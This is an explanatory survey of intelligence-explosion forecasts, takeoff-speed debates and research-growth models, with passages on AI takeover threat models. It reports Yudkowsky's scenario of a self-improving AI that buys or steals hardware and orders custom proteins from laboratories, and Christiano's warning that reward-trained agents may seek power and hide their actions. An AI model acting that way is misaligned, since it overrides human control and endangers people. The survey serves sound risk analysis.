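Several of the best-known predictions came from people who had built the field. In 1957, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the testable prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Simon made a much broader prediction in 1965, and Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made another in 1967.

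| Forecast | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, probably before 2000 | Wrong |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines that can do any work a man can do, by 1985 | Wrong |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI "substantially" solved within a generation | Wrong, if a generation is thirty years |
| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers with human-level intelligence by about 2010 | Wrong |
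| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045 | Open; he repeated both dates in 2024 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI, median 2052 | Open; she replaced it with 2040 in 2022 |
| Davidson, 2021 | An 8 percent chance of human-level AI by 2036 | Open; takes no account of what AI can do |
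| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines better at every task, median 2047 | Open; three years of progress have followed |

Every prediction in the table whose date has passed was too early. This is true of any such list made before human-level AI exists, because a prediction that is too late can't be proved wrong until human-level AI arrives. If it arrived in 2028, Vinge would be right, Kurzweil would be off by a year, and the medians from Cotra's original forecast and the 2023 survey would be much too late.

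The record of older forecasts is still a good reason to ignore a date given without a method. It is a weaker reason to doubt the newer forecasts, which are based on measurements and have followed a different pattern. Over five years, for example, the Metaculus median fell from about fifty years away to about six.

### Whether recent forecasts erred early or late

Nobody can check a forecast of human-level AI before such AI arrives, but many forecasters also predicted how AI would do on particular tests, which can be checked sooner. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best AI scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13 percent by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50 percent.

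The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which participants estimated the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists put it at 8.6 percent, and people with an outstanding record of predicting other events put it at 2.3 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Others made the opposite mistake and expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought AI might reach a horizon of eight hours by that August. GPT-5, the best model at the time, reached a little over two. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its figures for 2025 in *Grading AI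 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

In 2026 even well-informed forecasters were too cautious again. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40. By March a new model had reached 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) she conceded that her forecast already looked much too conservative and predicted more than 100 hours. In November METR reported a horizon of about a working week, which lies between her two forecasts, though it was measured on a different set of tasks.

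The AI Futures Project has changed direction too. After finding its 2025 scenario too fast, the group used a model that proved too slow. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo's version of that model, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times in November. The group now believes that AI is providing that speedup. It has several explanations for the error but has not firmly concluded which is right, and that is a reason for caution about its new dates too. Its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can be checked within thirteen months.

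## Why human-level AI is taken as the starting point of an explosion

Surveyed researchers estimated when machines will do every task better than people, while the AI Futures Project predicts an AI that is superb at one job, AI research. Early writers on the singularity rarely separated the two, because AI that can do all intellectual work can also improve AI. They therefore treated human-level AI as the point where an explosion could start.

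### From one researcher to millions

Because software can be copied, a company with the first AI to match a human researcher could soon have many copies of it. A single copy would add little, since AI companies already employ thousands of researchers.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for uncertainty gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

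The estimate generously assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all this computing power for research and none for its customers. Even if the AI cost a hundred times as much to run and OpenAI used only a tenth of its computing power for research, there would still be 20,000 artificial researchers.

The number of artificial researchers could also grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. People need years of training to join such an effort. A company could probably run twenty times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more chips.

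Genewein and colleagues list several other advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve.

| Advantage | What it would mean for research |
|---|---|
| Exact copying | One experienced researcher becomes thousands, all with the same memories |
| Speed | Better chips make every copy think faster |
| Shared learning | Developers can pass on what one copy learns to all the others |
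| Reading and memory | A researcher can take in several books within seconds |
| Independence from hardware | A researcher can pause, resume, or move to a faster computer |

Nobody knows how much faster research would go with so many researchers, who would have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments. Chan and colleagues suggest considering the reverse case, in which having a tenth as many human researchers would probably slow AI progress dramatically.

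Speed and numbers help only if each copy is good enough. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh adapts an idea of Vinge's to argue that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a similar point about numbers. In the standard economic model of research, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. His own model therefore separates an AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the amount of research it does with a given amount of computing power.

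This distinction explains why human level seems so important. An AI below that level may be unable to do some research tasks, and running more copies of it doesn't help with those. A human-level AI can, by definition, do all of them.

The argument requires AI that matches good AI researchers, but some definitions of human level require less. Genewein and colleagues mean roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks, and Chalmers requires only the intelligence of an average human. The average person can't design a neural network, and a million copies of that person couldn't either, at least without a long education.

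Genewein and colleagues also argue that AI might not have to improve itself to become superintelligent. They define superintelligence roughly as outperforming tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Millions of very fast copies of an AI no cleverer than a person might meet that standard together. That would depend on which problems the copies could divide up, a question Genewein and colleagues leave open.

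### Methods that lead past human level

An AI that matches people might still be unable to surpass them. Chalmers's second premise, which he calls the extension premise, covers the step from matching to surpassing. It depends mainly on whether the first human-level AI comes from an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.

Copying a brain may not be extendible. Better scans and more detailed simulations make the copy closer to the original person, so they stop helping once the copy behaves just like the original. Engineers could still run the copy on faster hardware or try changes that nobody could make to a living brain, but any gain in intelligence would then come from those changes rather than from better copying.

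Machine learning looks more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and let it learn for longer. Walsh objected in 2016 that progress in learning algorithms had been neither especially fast nor easy. But according to figures reported by Genewein and colleagues, the computation needed to match the best image classifier of 2012 has fallen each year since then to about a third of what it was the year before.

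A more serious doubt is that learning from human examples is a kind of copying. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", the idea that AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. They think it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity, since it would lack even calculus.

This limit doesn't apply to every kind of machine learning. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and became better than any human. Training on tasks that a computer can check avoids the limit in a similar way. AI research is fairly well suited to this kind of training, because AI systems can test a change to a training method and measure whether the resulting model is better. It is less clear that machine learning would pass human level in fields where feedback is slow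 or a matter of judgment.

Someone could also reject the extension premise by claiming that human intelligence is the maximum, or that the most intelligent thing people can build is exactly as intelligent as they are. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible, and either would be a remarkable coincidence.

### Whether human level is special

Walsh expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that anything special would happen when it did. In what he called the anthropocentric argument, he pointed out that intelligence lies on a wide spectrum, from cockroaches through mice to people, and that people themselves vary. He asked whether the explosion would begin when AI passed the average person or the most intelligent person who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin showed that humans are less special than they had thought, and Walsh expected AI to show the same about human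 intelligence. He conceded that some level of intelligence may be a tipping point, but saw no reason for it to be the human level.

One reply is that people are the only creatures intelligent enough to design new intelligence. Walsh objects that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. People may not be intelligent enough to build human-level AI, and even AI that surpasses them may not be intelligent enough to start an explosion.

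The first of these doubts is irrelevant to what happens after human-level AI exists, because by then people will have built it. The second is a good objection, because being able to build an equal doesn't guarantee being able to build something more intelligent. This is why Chalmers needs the extension premise.

*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives a mathematical reason for thinking that human level is special. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly the same functions as a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. But this is a poor reason to expect an explosion at human level, because ordinary computers, apart from their limited memory, have had the same universality for over seventy years. Even a phone that can't do AI research has it.

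Yampolskiy also quotes a more cautious passage from his earlier work, where he says that nobody knows the minimum intelligence needed for self-improvement. A system below human level might have enough. Human level might also be too low, since people have access to their own source code, DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. This comparison makes self-improvement look harder than it would be for AI because, as Yampolskiy points out, developers can change a program quickly, unlike DNA.

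Walsh asks which humans AI has to match, and the best answer is probably today's AI researchers. They are the only known example of intelligence that improves AI, so their level is known to be enough for the kind of progress AI has made so far. A lower level may also be enough, and other human abilities may not matter.

### AI that automates AI research first

If an explosion depends on skill at AI research, AI could start one while it is still worse than people at many other things. Chan and colleagues think AI may well take over AI research before most other work. AI research happens mostly on computers and often has clear measures of success. AI companies also know this work better than they know other fields, and automating it would give them a large advantage over competitors.

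For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar order of events, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of the research and finally works on its own. Researchers at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. The sample was not representative, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers had approached some of them because they had written about self-improving AI.

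On this view, an explosion could begin before human-level AI exists and produce it within months. AI might also do most office work as well as people do but be unable to come up with good new ideas for AI research. The economic effects would then be enormous, but there would be no explosion. So a forecast of human-level AI, even one with the right date, is not a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

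However, AI research requires a range of skills, including mathematics, writing, planning and deciding which ideas deserve an expensive experiment. AI that could do all of this would probably be good at many other jobs too, so there may be little time between full automation of AI research and human-level AI.

But an explosion may not require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every research task, though the share left to people keeps shrinking. For example, this share might halve whenever the level of AI technology doubles, so after ten doublings people would do about 0.1 percent of the tasks. Progress explodes only if this share shrinks fast enough and AI also becomes more efficient fast enough. Faster progress on one doesn't make up for slow progress on the other. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the gains from automation had not yet reached the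 threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

### Uneven abilities

The idea of a single human level is also misleading because AI is much better at some things than at others. Today's models do research mathematics, but Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

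Human-level AI has to match people at essentially everything, so it arrives only when the last important ability reaches human level. If AI surpassed the best programmers in 2027 but couldn't manage a long project as well as a person until 2033, it would reach human level in 2033, after six years of being better than any human at programming. So there may never be an AI that is about as good as a person at everything. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first AI to reach median human level on most tasks will already be superhuman at many of them.

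People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, which is why many psychologists speak of general intelligence. Chalmers warns that these correlations may not hold in machines. If they don't, an explosion in skill at AI research might add little to machines' skill at medicine or diplomacy. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in areas such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

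### Systems that can model themselves

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a threshold that doesn't depend on matching human abilities. They start from a puzzle that interested John von Neumann. Machines usually build things less complex than themselves, but living things have offspring as complex as they are, and over many generations more complex. He concluded that machines above a critical level of complexity can build others at least as complex as themselves, while machines below it can build only simpler ones. His design for a self-reproducing machine includes its own blueprint. One part builds a new machine from the blueprint, another copies the blueprint, and a controller attaches the copy to the new machine.

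Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which they call introspection. A system reaches it when it can simulate its own workings and use the results to change itself. They show that a program can do this by simulating itself for a limited number of steps, evaluating the outcome and rewriting its own code. They also prove that any self-contained program that can deliberately change every part of itself must contain a full description of itself. They don't prove that the changes would be improvements.

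They conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". For example, models can often estimate whether their answers are correct, but there is no established evidence that they can inspect and control their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

The proof is about a program that works on itself without outside help, whereas AI researchers usually work on some other system. A model at an AI company can read the code that trains its successor, change it and measure the results. Human researchers have improved AI for seventy years without being able to simulate their own brains. Introspection might help an artificial researcher, but it doesn't seem necessary for an explosion.

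### Societies of agents

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the idea of a single mind that crosses a threshold and then improves itself. They say it is unclear what "human scale" means, because human intelligence is already collective. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what role the accounts played in the wider economy, but the system he worked in could do more than he could. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from larger groups, language and writing, not from better individual brains.

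Evans and colleagues see something similar inside AI models that reason at length before answering. When developers rewarded models only for correct answers, the models began to produce internal debates between different points of view. Experiments that encouraged these debates suggested they were partly responsible for the models' accuracy. Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow "like a city", as billions of people work with even larger numbers of AI agents.

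A good objection to comparing AI with one person is that researchers rely on colleagues, textbooks and software, so an AI that matched one researcher would not match the community that makes progress. Copies of the AI could form a community, though perhaps not a very good one. Human groups do well partly because their members differ, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much near-identical models would gain from working together.

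But growth through societies could be very fast. A society of twenty million artificial researchers might do years of AI research in months. Evans and colleagues expect people to keep an important part in the work, which would probably make progress slower. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed said instead that once people become the bottleneck, companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means".

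## Arguments for an abrupt and for a gradual takeoff

If AI takes over AI research, superintelligence might follow within days, or only after years of visible progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 and again at a live debate in June 2011 (Dai and Crowley list the stages in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, made a new case for a gradual takeoff in 2018. Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things.

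### Measuring the speed of a takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarizes his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries).

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed a test based on the world economy instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growing by 19 percent a year, about six times the usual 3 percent, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world has seen. The test is whether growth passes through intermediate speeds on the way up, which in the past it nearly always did. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled without having doubled earlier over a period four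 times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC, so the Industrial Revolution was gradual by this standard.

A takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still be very quick. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, imagines AI that can replace people perfectly and whose output triples every year. Suppose that human output starts at 100 and grows by 3 percent a year, while AI output starts at 1.4:

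| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 226 | 54% |
| 5 | 116 | 340 | 456 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles in the first four years, before it first doubles in a single year. So the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, though AI grows from 1 percent of the economy to three quarters of it in five years.

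Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares fast but continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is too steep for anyone to want to ski down. Tom Davidson built a model in which AI improves without jumps, and in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* he estimated how long it would take to go from AI that can do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. He put the chance that this would take less than three months at about 10 percent, less than a year at 25 percent, less than three years at 50 percent, and less than ten years at 80 percent.

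Christiano's test and a measure of AI's abilities can also lead to opposite conclusions. If a company's AI improved smoothly for two years but hardly anyone outside the company used it, output might stay on trend and then shoot up.

### The step from apes to humans

Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only about six million years ago. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, but only humans do physics. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that evolution did not take longer and longer to produce each gain in intelligence. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, for example, did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admits that this is extremely oversimplified. If a fairly small change to an ape's brain led to farming and spaceflight,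 a small change to an AI system might have an equally large effect.

Christiano replied that evolution did not select for skill at technology. Chimpanzees are bad at technology because it never mattered to their survival, so when an ability that happened to be useful for technology appeared, its effects looked sudden. AI developers try to make each system as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that what evolution selected for is irrelevant, because the human brain shows that a small change in design can open up a huge range of abilities, and AI developers could stumble on such a change too.

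The example is good evidence that such changes exist, but poor evidence of how quickly one would transform the world. Modern humans lived for some 300,000 years before they had modern science, and much of their power comes from knowledge inherited from earlier generations. An AI wouldn't have to wait for that knowledge to build up, because it can learn from what people have written. But today's models have already learned from it, so part of this gain has already occurred.

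### A missing insight

Another argument for a jump is that AI may be missing a single ingredient, and everything will start working once somebody finds it. Christiano thought this unlikely because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first. Yudkowsky's counterexamples include the Wright brothers' airplane and Bitcoin. The Wright brothers had not first built an airplane that flew 80 percent slower, and nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

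The history of language models fits Christiano's view better. The Transformer, the network design behind them, was a major insight in 2017, but nine years of larger training runs and many smaller improvements have followed it. This doesn't rule out another insight with quicker effects.

Yudkowsky has a better argument for an abrupt takeoff, which does not depend on a missing insight. In Fermi's reactor of 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Some of these appeared only after a delay, so the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and Fermi could shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. Yudkowsky points out that if the average had been about 0.6 percent higher, enough to reach 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The growth that took 28 minutes would then have taken 1.4 seconds.

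Yudkowsky's reactor example shows that a small, smooth change in a feedback loop can have abrupt results, though he doesn't claim that AI behaves like uranium. Christiano is surely right that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, but we can't infer from this whether the mediocre stage will last five years or a month.

### Spare computing power

If superintelligence requires only better software, the hardware to run it may already exist when somebody writes that software. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, the first AI that can keep improving itself rewrites its own code and buys or steals far more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

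The argument from spare computing power was more convincing when AI projects were small. Developers now spend billions of dollars on computers and use nearly all of them, so an AI could not suddenly find a thousand times as much computing power idle, but it could make better use of the computers it had. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that training a human-level model might take 100,000 times as many operations as a human brain performs while a person grows up. Better algorithms might close much of that gap without any new computers. The argument therefore now depends mainly on software being inefficient, and on how quickly AI researchers could find better algorithms.

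### Many small improvements

Hanson expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, in which many people improved many technologies and each improvement helped with others (Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*). In Yudkowsky's summary, which Hanson had not confirmed, a single AI would contribute very little compared with an economy of seven billion people. AI would do a small share of the world's intellectual work at first and a larger share as it got cheaper. Growth would speed up gradually, and no project would get far ahead of the others.

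Yudkowsky replies that past economic growth is a poor guide, because people could never reinvest their gains in better brains. Farming and science made societies richer without giving anyone faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve the machinery it thinks with.

This is a fair objection to simply extending old growth curves, but it doesn't show that one project would get far ahead. If several companies have similar AI systems, they could all use those systems for research at about the same time. Hanson's version would still be fast, since he predicted that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

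### What the two sides got right

Several of these predictions can now be partly checked. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, AI can predict protein structures only after it has greatly improved itself. But Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which could do nothing else, predicted them well in 2020. Very powerful tools came before general intelligence, as Hanson would have expected, although AlphaFold 2's lead over earlier programs was larger than most specialists thought possible.

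Hanson did worse on how AI would acquire knowledge. One of his posts in the debate he and Yudkowsky later published as a book is called "I Heart Cyc", after a project to type in common sense by hand, one fact at a time. Hanson was right that AI would need an enormous amount of knowledge, but today's models got it from a general learning method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Hanson's doubts about a runaway leader have held up better so far. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have repeatedly overtaken each other on METR's time horizons.

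In early 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded their odds that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky more than 16. AI reached the gold standard in 2025, which favors Yudkowsky, but only modestly, since he had given that outcome about twice the probability Christiano had. Google DeepMind's system had also missed gold by a single point the year before, so a slightly worse version did come first, as the gradual view predicts.

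Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about the economy. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay near its trend until AI abruptly takes over, partly because regulation and habit slow the adoption of new technology. Christiano expected economic growth to speed up visibly first. Output is still close to its trend, but this would count against Christiano's view only if superintelligence arrived soon.

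### Christiano's warning

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He estimated the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and said that these numbers did not come from a precise model.

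Christiano expects AI to be able to take over AI research completely within several months to several years. He thinks that within six months of that, recursive self-improvement could bring more progress in algorithms than the nine years since the Transformer, and lead to superintelligence. Developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If people build superintelligence without better methods of control, Christiano expects them to lose control of it permanently and says most people could die.

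In an interview published two months later (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He also said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longtime believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. His new scenario is still gradual in the sense that AI has been taking over more and more research tasks for years, but it may not pass his own test for a slow takeoff. If world output first doubled in a single year in 2029, a slow takeoff would require output to have doubled between the end of 2024 and the end of 2028. After two years of growth at about 3 percent, it would have to grow by 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

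Even a gradual takeoff could leave society little time to adjust, though people sometimes assume otherwise. In a 2018 essay, Christiano put the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI at a few years, which is not long to write laws or learn how to control a new kind of machine.

### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology could advance as much in ten years as it normally would in a hundred, even without a sudden jump in AI. If the technology of the last century had arrived in the decade after 1925, people would have walked on the Moon in 1929. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People would still have thought at their normal speed, as if they were living through the real century but awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

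Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year running a model of a given ability takes a tenth as much computing power, and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. This growth barely affects the world's total research effort while AI's share is small, but once AI contributes as much as human researchers, even much slower growth would soon multiply the total.

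Ten times as much research would not make technology advance ten times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the rate of progress rises with effort to the power ¾, so a tenfold speedup takes 10^(4/3), or about 21.5 times the effort. Ideas also get harder to find as technology advances. To keep up the tenfold pace, effort would have to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4 percent. Over a decade, that comes to

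21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

times the original effort. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing when AI matches human researchers, and AI doesn't speed up its own development. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times in a decade, which is far more than 620.

Thinking is only part of research, though. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients, instant design would shorten the wait from ten years to eight. Mathematics and computer science would speed up much more than drug development or particle physics.

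MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by treating research as 70 percent thinking and 30 percent physical work and equipment, roughly their shares of research spending. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, the required increase in thinking rises from 620-fold to about 7,000-fold, which is still well within their conservative scenario. But under this formula, enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments. In a footnote they try a less generous formula, in which each doubling of effort adds only a fixed amount to the rate of progress. A ten-millionfold increase then barely produces the tenfold speedup, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case is no longer clear.

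They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. AI could plan experiments much more carefully, replace some with simulations and reuse old data. Progress in some fields could also make up for delays in others. This seems reasonable for technology as a whole, but a particular drug could still be delayed.

### From technology to factories

Better technology doesn't produce much until someone builds the machines that use it. More factories are of little use today without more workers, but robots would remove that limit because factories can make them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used United States government data on what 402 industries buy from each other to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. If the economy reinvested everything it could, its output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after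 allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, that output would double every 20 months. The calculation assumes AI that can do human work and control robots, but no new technology and no superintelligence.

That speed applies once the robots exist. Binder finds that total output would take several years to double at first, because there would be few robots and few machines for making them. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. If total output followed the same path, an industrial takeoff could pass Christiano's test even after a very abrupt takeoff in AI.

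Robot production shows how the build-up might go. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production had been doubling every six months. At that pace, it would reach 500,000 a year in two and a half years. Current supplies of precision gears would limit production to about that number, though Epoch AI expects the supplies to grow.

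In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, the AI avoids this wait by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories, getting custom proteins back within days and using them to build molecular factories. Nobody has shown that this would work, but living things do reproduce much faster than factories. A fruit fly population can double its total mass in less than a week, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that industry might grow that fast if robots could copy themselves as quickly. They don't claim that engineers will achieve this, since the fly shows only that such fast copying is possible, as the brain does for human-level intelligence.

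## How AI research could speed itself up

Robots and factories take time to build, but AI that does AI research could improve its own software on computers that AI companies already have. Better software lets the same computers run more artificial researchers, but each further improvement gets harder to find. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on which effect is stronger. Economists have an equation for comparing the two, and most recent estimates of an intelligence explosion use it.

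### Growth that feeds on itself

Suppose that *A* is the amount of something that grows faster the more of it there already is, like money in a savings account. A simple way to write this is

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*p*

The left side is the speed at which *A* grows, *k* is a constant, and the exponent *p* measures how strongly the speed depends on *A*. Going from 2 to 4 is twice as far as going from 1 to 2, but *A* moves 2^*p* times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^*p*, or 2^(1−*p*), times as long as the one before.

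If *p* is 1, every doubling of *A* takes the same time, so *A* grows exponentially. If *p* is ½, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so *A* keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate. If *p* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

If *p* is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If the first doubling takes a time *T* and each later one takes a fraction *q* of the time the previous one took, the curve reaches infinity after a time *T*/(1 − *q*). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this singular growth. Such a curve can still be a good model before that point, just as exponential growth describes the start of many processes that can't continue forever.

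If machines design faster machines, and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last (two years, then one year, then half a year), the growth follows this equation with *p* = 2, and speed would reach infinity after four years. Ord credits this series to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1985.

### Jones's equation for research

Solomonoff's series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, though in practice chip companies have needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that allows for this:

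d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labor, and δ is how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers who duplicate or hinder each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 0.4, that rate falls by about a quarter each time technology doubles.

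To apply the equation to AI, let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Suppose also that AI does all the research. The amount of labor is then computing power times efficiency, or *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × (*C* × *A*)^λ × *A*^(1−β) = δ*C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

If the computing power *C* stays fixed, δ*C*^λ is a constant. What remains is the simple growth equation with

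*p* = 1 + λ − β

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent would be 1 − β, and progress would slow down in percentage terms. Artificial researchers add λ to the exponent because better software increases their number. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the work.

With this exponent, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. For λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, that is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87. If the first doubling takes six months, all the doublings together take 6/(1 − 0.87) months, or about 3.9 years. If instead λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and the total time grows without limit.

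| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent *p* | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | 3.6 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Infinity | 3.9 years | Never | Never |

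The three cases differ greatly after ten years but are hard to tell apart after one. Efficiency doubles about twice in the first year in all three, and nobody can measure software progress precisely enough to notice a difference of a few weeks per doubling.

### Two meanings of *r*

Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while most other papers on this subject use it for the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research. Both are above 1 when λ is larger than β, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats the exponent being above 1 and the ratio being above 1 as equivalent conditions. But with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. Here *r* means the ratio.

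The ratio *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. It is useful because researchers can estimate it before AI does any research. If both grow steadily, *r* is the doubling time of the effort divided by the doubling time of efficiency. For example, if effort doubles every twelve months and efficiency every eight, *r* is 1.5.

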